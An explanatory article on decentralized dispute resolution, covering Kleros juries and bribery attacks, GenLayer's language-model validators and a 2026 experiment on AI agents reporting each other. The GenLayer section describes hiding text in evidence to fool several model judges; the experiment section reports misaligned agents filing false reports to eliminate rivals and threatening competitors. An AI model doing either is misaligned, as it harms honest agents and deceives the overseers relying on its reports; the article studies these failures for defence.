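In October 2026 Polymarket began testing new contracts, which it planned to use for all new markets from November 2. According to The Block, the contracts can draw on UMA, Chainlink and other data sources. Disputes on the UMA route can still end in a token vote, according to OpenZeppelin's audit, but a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly, for instance if a fault blocks the UMA route. Wider use of that power would make Polymarket more like its rival Kalshi, which decides disputes itself under rules filed with a US regulator.

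More data sources will help with questions of fact, but no price feed can say whether Zelenskyy's jacket was part of a suit.

Liu and colleagues propose that, after a vote, anyone who thinks the ruling was false could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to examine it. The original payouts would stand, but the reviewer could confiscate the stake of voters who had supported a false answer and use it to compensate the people who lost money. Attackers would then lose their stake whatever happened to the token's price.

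Voters would need a reward for putting that much at risk and checking the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, $480 per vote was enough for 99% of the markets that had enough stake behind them, even with a high estimate of the cost of checking. The main drawback is that everyone would have to trust the reviewer, and a token vote is meant to avoid that. The reviewer also could not fairly punish anyone for how they interpreted an ambiguous question.

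## Kleros and GenLayer: staked juries of people and of language models

UMA lets everyone who has staked its token vote on every dispute. Kleros, a dispute service on the Ethereum blockchain, draws a few jurors at random for each case and adds more only if somebody appeals. Lesaege, George and Ast (2020), in *Kleros*, give the example of a French entrepreneur who hires a programmer in Guatemala to build a website and is unhappy with the result. The dispute is over a couple of hundred dollars, too little to pay for a lawyer on another continent.

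### How a case proceeds

The parties choose Kleros in advance by naming it in the smart contract that holds the payment. Suppose the shop and the translation firm did this for their $100 catalogue. Their dispute would go through five steps:

1. Both sides submit evidence. The contract lists the possible rulings, such as a full refund or no refund.
2. Kleros draws jurors, say three, from the people who have staked its token, PNK, in a court that specializes in the subject. The chance of selection is proportional to the stake.
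3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policies, then vote. In courts with secret ballots, each juror first submits a hash of the vote and a random number, and reveals both when voting ends.
4. The ruling with the most votes wins. A party that disagrees can appeal to a new jury with twice as many jurors plus one.
5. After the last appeal, jurors who voted against the final ruling lose a deposit. In each round, the jurors who voted for it share the fees and the lost deposits.

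Drawing jurors by stake stops anyone from packing a jury with fake accounts, because splitting tokens among many accounts doesn't change the total chance of selection.

Appeals quickly become expensive because each one roughly doubles the jury, from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and then 31. If each juror receives $5, the first hearing costs $15 and the appeals cost $35, $75 and $155, so the third appeal costs more than the catalogue. Some contracts let outsiders pay a party's appeal fees in return for part of the other side's stake if that party wins. This helps a poor party with a good case, but only if outsiders think the case is good.

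Kleros says it has resolved more than 2,000 disputes since its launch, some with millions of dollars at stake. Polymarket's users now send about that many disputes to UMA in a year. Kleros (2025) reports that a test version of its next system, which runs on Arbitrum One, had reached 100 cases by September 2025.

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) pointed out that nobody had studied how often Kleros's juries rule wrongly, and nobody appears to have published such a study since. Counting how often jurors agree with the final ruling would not show how often the ruling is right, because Kleros pays them to agree with it.

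### Why jurors' pay depends on their votes

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) explains that a juror who receives the same fee for any vote can save time by voting at random. Kleros therefore makes careless jurors risk losing a deposit, and Lesaege and colleagues work out how large it should be.

Let M be the number of jurors, f the fee per juror, D the deposit and e the cost of studying the case. A careful juror votes for the winning answer with probability p and a lazy one with probability t. If the other jurors are careful, a careful juror gains on average

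(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e,

and a lazy juror gains

(f + D)(t/p)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D.

The deposit should make the first amount positive and the second negative. Suppose three jurors each receive a $10 fee, studying the case costs $4, and a careful juror picks the winning answer 80% of the time.

| Lazy method | Deposit | Careful juror's average gain | Lazy juror's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
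| Flip a coin | $10 | $5.84 | $2.40 |
| Flip a coin | $20 | $5.76 | −$1.40 |
| Choose the side that wins 70% of cases | $20 | $5.76 | $6.04 |
| Choose the side that wins 70% of cases | $70 | $5.36 | −$0.56 |

A $20 deposit deters jurors from flipping a coin, but a juror who always votes for the usual winner earns more than a careful one. The 70% figure is realistic. In 2018 Kleros ran a pilot called Doges on Trial, in which jurors decided whether submitted images showed a "doge", a dog from a popular internet joke. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that about 70% of all votes were for "not doge". A court whose cases usually end the same way needs much larger deposits, so jurors also lose more when they make an honest mistake.

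### Guessing what the other jurors will say

These calculations assume that the other jurors are trying to find the truth. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on an answer that stands out, which he called a focal point. Kleros relies on the truth being the focal point for its jurors. A juror who expects the others to vote truthfully earns the most by doing the same.

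But the same is true of any other shared expectation. Suppose a juror believes the translation firm is in the right, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the jury will favor the shop. Voting with the ruling earns $10 and voting against it costs $20. The juror would lose $11 on average by voting for the firm and gain $1 by voting for the shop.

*Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller, 2026) argues that many disputes have no focal point, because parties would usually settle if the right answer were obvious. Where a focal point exists, it may be a shared prejudice or a habit of splitting the difference. The paper concludes that Kleros rulings should not count as arbitral awards.

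Focal points can be unclear even in Schelling's own example, in which two people must choose where to meet in New York without communicating. Lesaege and colleagues give noon at Grand Central Terminal as the usual answer, while Hochgürtel suggests many people would choose noon at Times Square.

Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* gives the project's reply, which is that its jurors, unlike people facing arbitrary puzzles of this kind, have evidence and rules that should allow them to recognize the fairer answer while thinking independently. This defence is reasonable for cases where most people would agree after reading the file. In the catalogue dispute, for instance, jurors could compare the delivered prices with the originals. The defence is weaker if the dispute is about whether the German reads well.

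Appeals also give jurors a reason to resist a mistaken majority. A juror's pay depends on the final ruling, so a juror who expects a larger jury to correct the mistake should vote truthfully. If two of three jurors vote the wrong way and an appeal overturns their ruling, the third collects both of their deposits and all the fees for that round. But the last jury's ruling can't be appealed, so its members can only try to match each other.

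The list of possible rulings can also lead jurors to the wrong one. Suppose about a tenth of the catalogue's prices are wrong, and the contract lets jurors choose a refund of $8, $10, $12 or $100. Those who think the refund should be about $10 may split their votes among the first three options, and $100 could win with less than half the votes. Jurors who foresee this may vote for $100 themselves. Lesaege and colleagues planned to replace this voting rule with one that lets jurors rank the options.

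Majority reports can fail badly when the people reporting have money at stake. In an experiment in *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024), groups of 15 people saw one side of a coin, and each person privately reported whether it was heads or tails. Everyone knew the answer, but when most of the group could gain from a false report, the truth emerged at most 25% of the time. Adding a small reward for matching the majority made false reports more common. Players in the minority reported falsely about 60% of the time when matching the majority's false report earned them $1, and 80% of the time when it earned them $5.

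Kleros jurors normally have no outside financial interest in the ruling, and random selection makes it hard for a party to get its friends onto a jury. The experiment therefore models UMA, where many voters also bet on the outcome, better than it models Kleros. It still shows that rewards for agreement cannot replace impartial jurors. After Kleros has selected impartial jurors, a briber can also give them a reason to lie.

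### A bribe that can cost nothing

An ordinary bribe is expensive because the briber has to pay for every vote. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheaper one that Andrew Miller thought of that year. The briber promises jurors who vote for the false answer their normal reward, P, plus a small extra amount, epsilon, but only if that answer loses. A smart contract can hold the money, so jurors don't have to trust the briber.

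Suppose the normal reward for voting with the majority is $10 and the bribe is $11:

| | You vote for the truth | You vote for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | $10 | $11 from the briber |
| Most others vote for the lie | $0 | $10 |

Voting for the lie pays more whatever the others do, except for a juror whose vote decides the case, who earns $10 either way. If all the jurors follow their own interest, the lie wins and the briber pays nothing. The bribe works even on jurors who are sure it will fail, because they collect $11 if it does.

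Deposits force the attacker to promise a larger bribe. If a losing vote also forfeits a $20 deposit, the bribe has to be just over $30. Buterin mentions a proposal by Paul Sztorc to take more of the minority's deposits when a vote is close. The briber then has to set aside far more money, but still gets all of it back if the attack succeeds.

### Appeals, counter-bribes and forks

Appeals force the briber to win every round, including those with large juries. They also make the earlier rounds more expensive to bribe. Suppose all M jurors in a round take the bribe, but a later jury overturns their ruling. A single juror who had voted truthfully would have won the deposits of the other M − 1 jurors and kept their own. To keep jurors from voting truthfully, the briber must promise each one more than M deposits, or more than M² deposits in all. With a $20 deposit, and ignoring fees, the total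 must exceed $180 for a jury of three and $79,380 for a jury of 63.

A briber can avoid this cost by offering the bribe only to jurors in whichever round turns out to be last. But jurors who expect an appeal are then not guaranteed payment, and those who also expect the attack to fail should vote truthfully. Only jurors who know no further appeal is possible face the simple choice in the table.

Lesaege and colleagues used pictures of cats to test how jurors in the Doges on Trial pilot responded to these bribes. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, jurors took the guaranteed bribe in only 33 of 163 votes. In one case, the attacker won the first two rounds, but somebody appealed to a third jury that was not offered a bribe, and the attacker lost 14 votes to 0.

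Another case went through all five possible appeals. In the final round, where jurors knew the bribe applied to them, 24 of 122 votes were for the attacker. In the three rounds before that, when the bribe was offered but might not apply, the share was higher, at 30 of 99. Some of these jurors may have expected the attack to succeed, misunderstood the offer or had other reasons for their votes.

Kleros calculated that the pilot's result would be extremely unlikely if half of its tokens belonged to people who would take the bribe. But the calculation treats every vote as independent, and the jurors' tokens in the pilot came from only 49 accounts. Kleros also says that the same jurors tended to accept or refuse each time. It suggests that jurors may have refused because they wanted the project to succeed, found the offer hard to understand or suspected a trap in the briber's contract. Several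 said the bribes were too small. The pilot therefore shows that Kleros's early supporters resisted small bribes, but it is weak evidence of how strangers would respond to large ones.

The honest party can also make a counter-bribe. Suppose it promises $12 to each juror who votes for the truth if the truth loses. A juror who expects the truth to win now does better by voting for the lie, and one who expects the lie to win does better by voting for the truth. Let a be the extra amount the briber offers above the normal reward and b the extra amount the honest party offers. Jurors are indifferent between the two votes when the chance that the truth wins is

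b/(a + b).

If a is $1 and b is $2, this is two-thirds, and the briber has to pay whenever the truth wins. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* suggests that the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to the attack even without extra safeguards. But if the result depends on a bidding war, the richer side has the advantage.

Jurors could also take the briber's money and still defeat the attack. If 55 of 100 jurors vote for the truth and 45 for the lie, the truth wins and the briber owes $11 to each of the 45. The jurors profit as a group, but any one of the 55 could earn a dollar more by switching, since the truth would still win by 54 votes to 46. If enough of them switch, the lie wins. Buterin concluded that the jurors would need a way to commit themselves, and he knew of none that worked.

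He also considers letting each round decide how much the previous round's voters earn, much as Kleros does through appeals. A briber could defeat this by paying everyone in a much later round, regardless of who wins. Earlier voters who expect that round to go the briber's way then have a reason to vote the same way. Bribing the later round is expensive, but corrupting all the rounds before it adds little to the cost.

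The last defence is a fork, in which users create a copy of Kleros that rejects the attacker's ruling. If most users move to the copy, the attacker's tokens on the original lose much of their value. Without a fork, a successful attacker may lose nothing. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes the same weakness in other blockchain systems.

In 2020, Kleros had no formal procedure for a fork, in which token holders leave for a breakaway copy of the system. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a final vote in which every token holder would say how much support a fork would need before they joined it. People could then leave after an obvious fraud without splitting the community over an ordinary disagreement. A fork might punish the attacker, but it would not necessarily recover money already paid out under the disputed ruling.

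### Paying for agreement beyond chance

If jurors all voted "guilty" every time, they would earn full pay for agreeing, like the inspectors who called every file sound. Peer prediction is a group of methods for fixing this problem when nobody can check the truth. These methods compare people's reports with one another and pay for patterns of agreement that careless or coordinated reporting would not produce.

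Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one such rule in 2013. Each pair of jurors judges one case in common, and each juror also judges cases the other does not. The rule pays them for agreeing on the shared case and subtracts payment when their verdicts on unrelated cases match. Jurors who study the evidence should agree more often about the same case than about two different ones.

For example, suppose half of the accused are guilty, and each juror who studies a case is right 80% of the time. Two jurors agree on a shared case if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Each juror says "guilty" half the time, so their verdicts on unrelated cases match 50% of the time. If the payment for agreement is $100, each juror earns $68 − $50 = $18 on average.

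| What both jurors do | Agreement on the shared case | Agreement across unrelated cases | Pay for plain agreement | Pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the case and vote honestly | 68% | 50% | $68 | $18 |
| Always vote "guilty" | 100% | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | $50 | $0 |
| Study the case and vote the opposite | 68% | 50% | $68 | $18 |

Two jurors who always vote "guilty" earn $32 more than honest ones under plain agreement, without the effort of reading, but they earn nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If only one does this and the other is honest, they agree half the time on both kinds of case, so the lazy juror still earns nothing.

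The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness. Two jurors who reverse every verdict earn the same as two honest ones, because the payments don't depend on which word means "guilty". The rule therefore ensures only that no other equilibrium is more profitable than honesty.

The rule assumes that each case has two possible verdicts and that the cases are similar beforehand, so that agreement across unrelated cases is a fair measure of chance agreement. Jurors must use the same method on every case, which is easier to ensure if they do not know which case they share. Each juror must be right more often than not, and jurors' mistakes must be independent.

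The jurors also must not coordinate on an irrelevant detail of the case. Suppose both always vote for the party whose name comes first alphabetically. They would always agree on the shared case, but only half the time on unrelated ones. Each would earn $50, compared with $18 for an honest juror, and would do less work because names are easier to read than evidence.

The rule also has practical problems. An honest juror in the example has a 16% chance of losing $100, which happens when the two jurors disagree on the shared case but match on unrelated ones. It also needs similar disputes to compare, and many disputes have none. A marketplace with thousands of translation complaints could use the rule, but a court hearing one unusual contract could not.

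### Language models as jurors

Human jurors need days to reach a ruling and cost more than a small dispute is worth. GenLayer is a blockchain system that gives the work to language models. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy*, a ruling takes five steps:

1. The network picks five computers at random. These are its validators, and each runs a language model, which need not be the same one.
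2. One validator, the leader, reads the contract and the evidence and proposes a ruling.
3. The other four repeat the work with their own models and compare their results with the leader's.
4. If a majority considers the results equivalent, the network accepts the ruling. Otherwise it picks a new leader and starts again.
5. For a short period, anybody can post a bond and appeal.

Whoever writes the contract decides what counts as equivalent. Language models rarely produce the same text twice, so the validators cannot compare hashes as the referee in a blockchain dispute game does. In the catalogue dispute, the contract might treat two rulings as equivalent if they favor the same party and their refunds differ by less than $5. With a looser definition, the validators agree more often but also accept more of the leader's mistakes.

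In an appeal, the network adds validators, who vote on the existing ruling. If they reject it, the network roughly doubles the number of validators, keeping it odd, and appoints a new leader. All the validators, including the original ones, then vote on the new proposal. Appeals can continue until every validator in the network has taken part.

GenLayer says that a decision takes less than an hour and typically costs less than a dollar. If these figures are accurate, the system would be affordable for a $100 dispute. But GenLayer published them in May 2025, before it had a main network. It later planned two more test networks, Bradbury and Clarke, and a final round of security audits before launching the main network. It announced Bradbury in January 2026.

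On July 10, 2026, a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between AI agents. According to The Sociable (2026), the standard links existing protocols for identity, negotiation, contracts, payment and escrow so that an agent can use them together. Agents can take disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. The group includes the cryptocurrency exchange OKX and Matter Labs, which develops the blockchain network ZKsync.

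The Sociable's article doesn't report how many disputes have been handled, and it discloses that it features a client of a related company. The number of companies that signed up is evidence of commercial interest in the standard, but not of the quality of its rulings.

### How much a second model adds

GenLayer argues that a mixed group of models is hard to manipulate because an attack would have to work on most of them. This resembles the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. Under the theorem, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict if jurors make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time.

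If each of N jurors is right with probability p, the chance that an odd-sized jury has a correct majority is the sum of

C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of N. Five jurors who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 94% of the time. The appeals in Kleros would raise the figure from 90% with three jurors to 97% with seven. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, though, going from three jurors to seven lowers it from 35% to 29%.

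It matters just as much that jurors' mistakes are independent. In *Accord*, a design for a court like Kleros on the Solana blockchain, Schuh (2026) warns that jurors who share sources or professional biases are in effect a smaller jury. If one copy of a model is right 80% of the time, five copies that always give the same answer are also right 80% of the time.

Models probably fall between these extremes. The table gives four examples in which each juror is right 80% of the time on average.

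| How the jurors make mistakes | Accuracy of five jurors | Accuracy of a very large jury |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| All share one judgment in half of cases | 87% | 90% |
| All share one judgment in every case | 80% | 80% |
| Independently, but misleading evidence fools most of them in a quarter of cases | 81% | 75% |

In the last row, each juror is right 95% of the time in ordinary cases but only 35% of the time when the evidence is misleading. Adding jurors raises accuracy slightly in the ordinary cases but lowers it in the misleading ones, so a very large jury is less accurate than a single juror. This is a serious problem for appeals, because people are more likely to appeal difficult cases than easy ones.

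Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose panels of programs, language models and people to check other models' reasoning. They assume that each language model on a panel errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, and calculate an overall accuracy above 99.99% for some voting thresholds. If the language models all made the same mistakes, a panel of them would still be wrong 5% of the time, whatever its size.

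GenLayer's article gives no measurements of how often its validators make the same mistakes. A simple test would be to run the models on settled disputes with known answers. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 20% if they made the same errors. Using models from several companies does not guarantee independence, because the models may share much of their training data.

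A dishonest party can also look for evidence that misleads several models at once. Model judges can be easy to fool. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a model in training learned to do this by inserting text that looked like the judge's own. In a GenLayer dispute, a seller could hide similar text in a document that all five validators read.

Suppose a piece of hidden text has a 30% chance of fooling each model. If the chances are independent, it fools at least three of the five 16% of the time. But several popular models are available to the public, so the seller can test different versions before submitting one. With ten independent attempts against the same five models, the chance of finding a version that fools a majority rises to 83%.

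GenLayer has two defences against this. It selects validators at random, so the seller cannot know which models will read the document, and it can process text beforehand to remove hidden instructions. Random selection helps less if most validators use the same few models, because the seller can then guess which ones will read the document.

Kleros could have the same problem if its jurors rely on language models. It already publishes Kleros Skills, a set of instructions for AI agents on using its protocol. Three jurors who ask the same model how to vote may all make the same mistake, and the ruling would still look unanimous.

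## Language-model agents that report each other: a 2026 experiment

The operator of a platform with thousands of AI agents can't watch them all, so it may ask the agents to report each other's violations. But many of the agents compete with each other, and a successful report removes a rival. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt simulated such platforms with language models and compared five ways of handling the reports.

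### Three competitions

In the marketing simulation, 16, 32 or 64 agents advertise different products on one social network. Each agent writes a post every round, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.

In the chatbot simulation, agents meet in pairs and answer the same user request. Five simulated users pick the better answer, and the agent with more votes wins the round. The rules come from OpenAI's policies and cover matters such as harmful content and privacy.

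In the fishing simulation, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that can hold 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round, and its catch is its reward. The remaining fish reproduce, but they never add more than 225 a round, so 20 agents can sustain a catch of only about 11 each per round. If all 20 catch 100, 1,000 fish remain after the first round. These reproduce to 1,200, and the agents can catch all of them in the second. The rules, based on United Nations guidelines, require sustainable fishing.

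Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated every setting with eight random seeds. In any round, an agent could report others and give its reasons. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

Half of the agents in each run were misaligned, meaning that their training or instructions inclined them to misbehave. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt created these agents by training a model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in tasks that have nothing to do with it. In other runs, they prompted the model to win at all costs, and sometimes added a hint or a direct instruction to use reports against competitors. The well-behaved agents were trained on matching examples of good advice and secure code, or given a friendly prompt.

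### False reports against rivals

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad advice filed mostly false reports, although their training had never mentioned reports. The platform removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the others. One misaligned agent reported a competitor after writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Increasing the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples produced more false reports. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved the same way after the same training.

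In the fishing simulation, agents with this training reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, because the rival's votes go to the agents that remain. In the fishing simulation, removing an agent that takes 100 fish a round saves ten times as many fish as removing one that takes 10, so agents gain most from reporting those that break the rules.

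This explanation is plausible, but every agent's catch is also public, which makes overfishing easy to spot. Even with this information, agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the same fishery, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

The rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents, even though each removal is worth less in a larger group. With 64 votes to share, removing one of 16 agents raises the average from 4 votes to 4.27, while removing one of 64 raises it only from 1 to 1.02. The reporting condition predicts this, because agents lost nothing by reporting and reports always succeeded, so even a tiny gain was enough. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the models may also have been too unsophisticated to adjust.

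GPT-5 mini judged which agents had really broken the rules. A more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict on 81% to 89% of the agents. When the two disagreed, the second judge had usually found a violation that GPT-5 mini had missed. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call their violation rates conservative, but the missed violations also make false reports look more common than they were. In the chatbot simulation, the second judge found violations by 28% of the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Such errors probably don't explain the main finding, since GPT-5 mini also judged the reports made by well-behaved agents and rarely found those reports false.

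### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five procedures:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model read each report and the accused agent's last three rounds of activity. The platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked. If the model rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter.
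- **RepVote** gives every agent a reputation for accurate reporting and ignores accusations until enough reputation stands behind them.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last one did.

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the checking model has upheld, and f the number it has rejected. Under RepVote, the agent's reputation is

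(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the accused. When the total reaches 2/3, the platform checks the accusation, updates the reputation of every agent whose report counted toward the total, and resets the total to zero. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check.

Under EscRepVote, the first false report counts k times as much as a valid one, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on. The reputation becomes

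(2 + v)/(3 + v + kf(f + 1)/2).

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. An agent with two valid and two false reports then has a reputation of 4/14 under EscRepVote, compared with 4/7 under RepVote. One report from this agent is not enough to trigger a check in either case. But the totals accumulate, so it could still force a check by reporting the same rival twice under RepVote or three times under EscRepVote.

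The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from laundering their reputations by mixing accurate reports with false ones. The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to restore its reputation to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or above throughout can make 100 of them false under RepVote, 42 with the fixed penalty, and nine under EscRepVote.

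To see how the five procedures protect an honest agent, suppose a rival falsely reports it in each of 14 rounds, the checking model upholds 5% of false accusations, and each failed check counts as one false report.

| Procedure | Checks in 14 rounds | Chance of removing the honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 100% |
| Checked | 14 | 51% |
| Backfire | Usually 1 | 5% |
| RepVote | 6 | 26% |
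| EscRepVote | 4 | 19% |

Checked does badly because the rival loses nothing by trying again. Backfire does best here, but it can also remove honest reporters. If the checking model misses 20% of real violations, an agent that reports five real violators has a 67% chance of being removed.

Reputation protects an honest agent much less well against a group. Eight misaligned agents could take turns reporting the same honest agent for eight rounds, then report it in pairs for four rounds and in fours for two. Under EscRepVote, they would force a check in all 14 rounds and remove the honest agent 51% of the time, as under Checked. The misaligned agents in the simulations seldom tried to coordinate, and the paper's theory covers only a single reporter.

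EscRepVote also penalizes honest reporters too heavily for occasional mistakes. Under RepVote, the reputation of an agent whose reports are right 95% of the time settles at 0.95. Under EscRepVote, it stays below 2/3 after about 140 reports and keeps falling towards zero, because the penalties grow faster than the credit for accurate reports. This matters little in 15 rounds but would matter on a platform that runs for years. Counting only recent reports would help, but liars' old false reports would then stop counting against them.

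### How the procedures performed

Ye and Steinhardt scored each procedure by how much faster it removed agents that broke the rules than agents that didn't. Random removal scores 1, and a procedure that consistently removes rule-breakers at twice the rate of other agents scores 2. They used 12 settings, covering the three simulations and four kinds of misaligned agent.

| Procedure | Marketing, trained agents | Chatbot, trained agents | Fishing, trained agents | Lowest of 12 scores | Highest of 12 scores |
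|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Even a very small checking model helped. Checked beat Naive in 11 settings and tied with it in the other.

Backfire had some of the highest scores in the experiment, but also the lowest. It came first in five of the six settings where prompts hinted at or ordered false reports, because it quickly removed agents that filed many of them. It scored 0.72, worse than random removal, with trained agents in the chatbot simulation. The misaligned agents there were less reckless, while well-behaved agents sometimes filed mistaken reports or had accurate ones rejected, and the platform removed them for it.

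EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Under this procedure, an agent is never removed for making a false report, so honest mistakes do less harm than under Backfire. EscRepVote also used less computation for checking than Checked did in eight settings, because it ignored many reports from agents with poor records. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect would have good reason to choose it.

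The exact scores are noisy, though. Ye and Steinhardt also tested EscRepVote with different values of k, using only four seeds. In the marketing simulation with trained agents, the usual k of 3 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. In the chatbot simulation with agents told to win at all costs, k values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 scored 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, with no clear pattern. EscRepVote's consistency across many settings is therefore better evidence than its lead in any one of them.

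The simulations were also easier than a real platform. Ye and Steinhardt divided the agents into good and bad from the start, whereas a real agent might follow the rules until breaking them became profitable enough. No new agents joined, so an agent with a ruined reputation could not return under another name and start again with a reputation of 2/3. The agents also did not deliberately try to fool the checking model. The model reads the reporter's stated reasons, so a liar could hide instructions in them, and the same instructions could mislead even a panel of models.

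### Accusers who fear retaliation

The platform in these simulations never told agents who had reported whom, but in practice the accused can often guess. In the chatbot simulation, for example, only an agent's opponent sees its answer, so if the agent were removed, its owner would know whom to blame and could use other agents to retaliate. Some misaligned agents already used private messages to threaten competitors.

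Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse what an organisation should do when a wrongdoer can threaten a witness and nobody can verify the witness's report. They show that an organisation will stop receiving reports if it responds to them too strongly.

Suppose an employee sees a supervisor stealing, and speaking up is worth $2,000 to the employee. The supervisor can't see whether the employee complains, but can see whether the company investigates, and threatens to punish the employee if there is an investigation. If the company investigates every complaint and nothing else, a threat of slightly more than $2,000 in harm is enough to keep the employee quiet. The company then doesn't investigate, so the supervisor never has to carry out the threat.

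Now suppose the company investigates 70% of the time after a complaint and 40% of the time without one. Complaining raises the chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, so the supervisor has to threaten more than $6,667 in harm. To keep the threat credible, the supervisor must also carry it out 40% of the time even if the employee stays quiet. If each dollar of harm costs the supervisor 50 cents, silencing the employee now costs about $1,333 on average. But the company must also ignore some complaints and investigate some supervisors whom nobody has accused.

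Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some of the workers, the survey system changed a random share of "no" answers to "yes". If an answer leaked, a worker who had complained could say the system had changed it.

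The researchers could still estimate how many workers had complained. If the system changes a share g of the "no" answers and a share r of all the recorded answers are "yes", the share of workers who really complained is

(r − g)/(1 − g).

For example, if the system changes 20% of "no" answers and 24% of recorded answers are "yes", then 5% of workers complained.

The researchers summarise the results in VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023):

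| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it when the system changed some answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The survey could not verify the complaints, so some of the increase may be false complaints. But the workers had little to gain by lying, and fear of retaliation more likely explains the low figures under direct questioning.

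The method also limits what the company can do with a report. In the example with 24% "yes" answers, only about one in five recorded complaints is real. VoxDev suggests responses such as training or a more thorough annual review, and says firing a manager would require further investigation. Similarly, Ye and Steinhardt suggest that platforms could try milder penalties than removal, such as a temporary suspension or reduced visibility.

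Another way to avoid acting on a single doubtful report is to wait for a second accuser. At the clothing manufacturer, waiting would have missed most cases. Of the teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who reported it. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a company needs procedures it can start with one complaint. The chatbot simulation needs them too, because the only other agent that sees a harmful answer is the opponent.

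EscRepVote could be vulnerable to intimidation because it always checks an accusation from a reporter in good standing, so the accused can infer from a check that somebody complained. A platform could make this harder to infer by also checking some agents at random. That would take more computation, but a small checking model needs little, and random checks would also catch violations that no agent reports.

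### Limits on repeated challenges

An accuser can harm a rival without winning a dispute if each accusation forces the rival to defend itself. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this in a knowledge base that many AI agents maintain together. After a fixed number of disputes, an entry stays as it is until an administrator reviews it. Each agent can also file only a limited number of disputes in a given period, a rule adapted from Wikipedia's restrictions on editors who repeatedly undo each other's changes.

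Only agents with a good reputation can file an ordinary dispute. They gain reputation if they win and lose some if they don't. An entry's contributor gets a bonus if the entry survives, which partly makes up for the trouble of defending it. Johnson recommends capping this bonus so that agents can't earn it by having friends dispute their entries.

Any agent can file an urgent report about illegal content, leaked personal data or immediate harm. If a moderator finds the report credible, the platform hides the entry while a panel reviews it. Because a false report can hide an entry before the panel finishes its review, an unfounded urgent report carries a larger penalty than an unsuccessful dispute.

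A language-model agent may not remember that the platform has punished it, so a penalty may not change its behavior. Johnson therefore wants the platform to enforce restrictions automatically and, in serious cases, notify the agent's operator. The platform would quarantine agents whose errors look random, reducing their influence over votes while their operators fixed them. This would be gentler than Backfire, which removes a reporter for one rejected report, whatever the cause.

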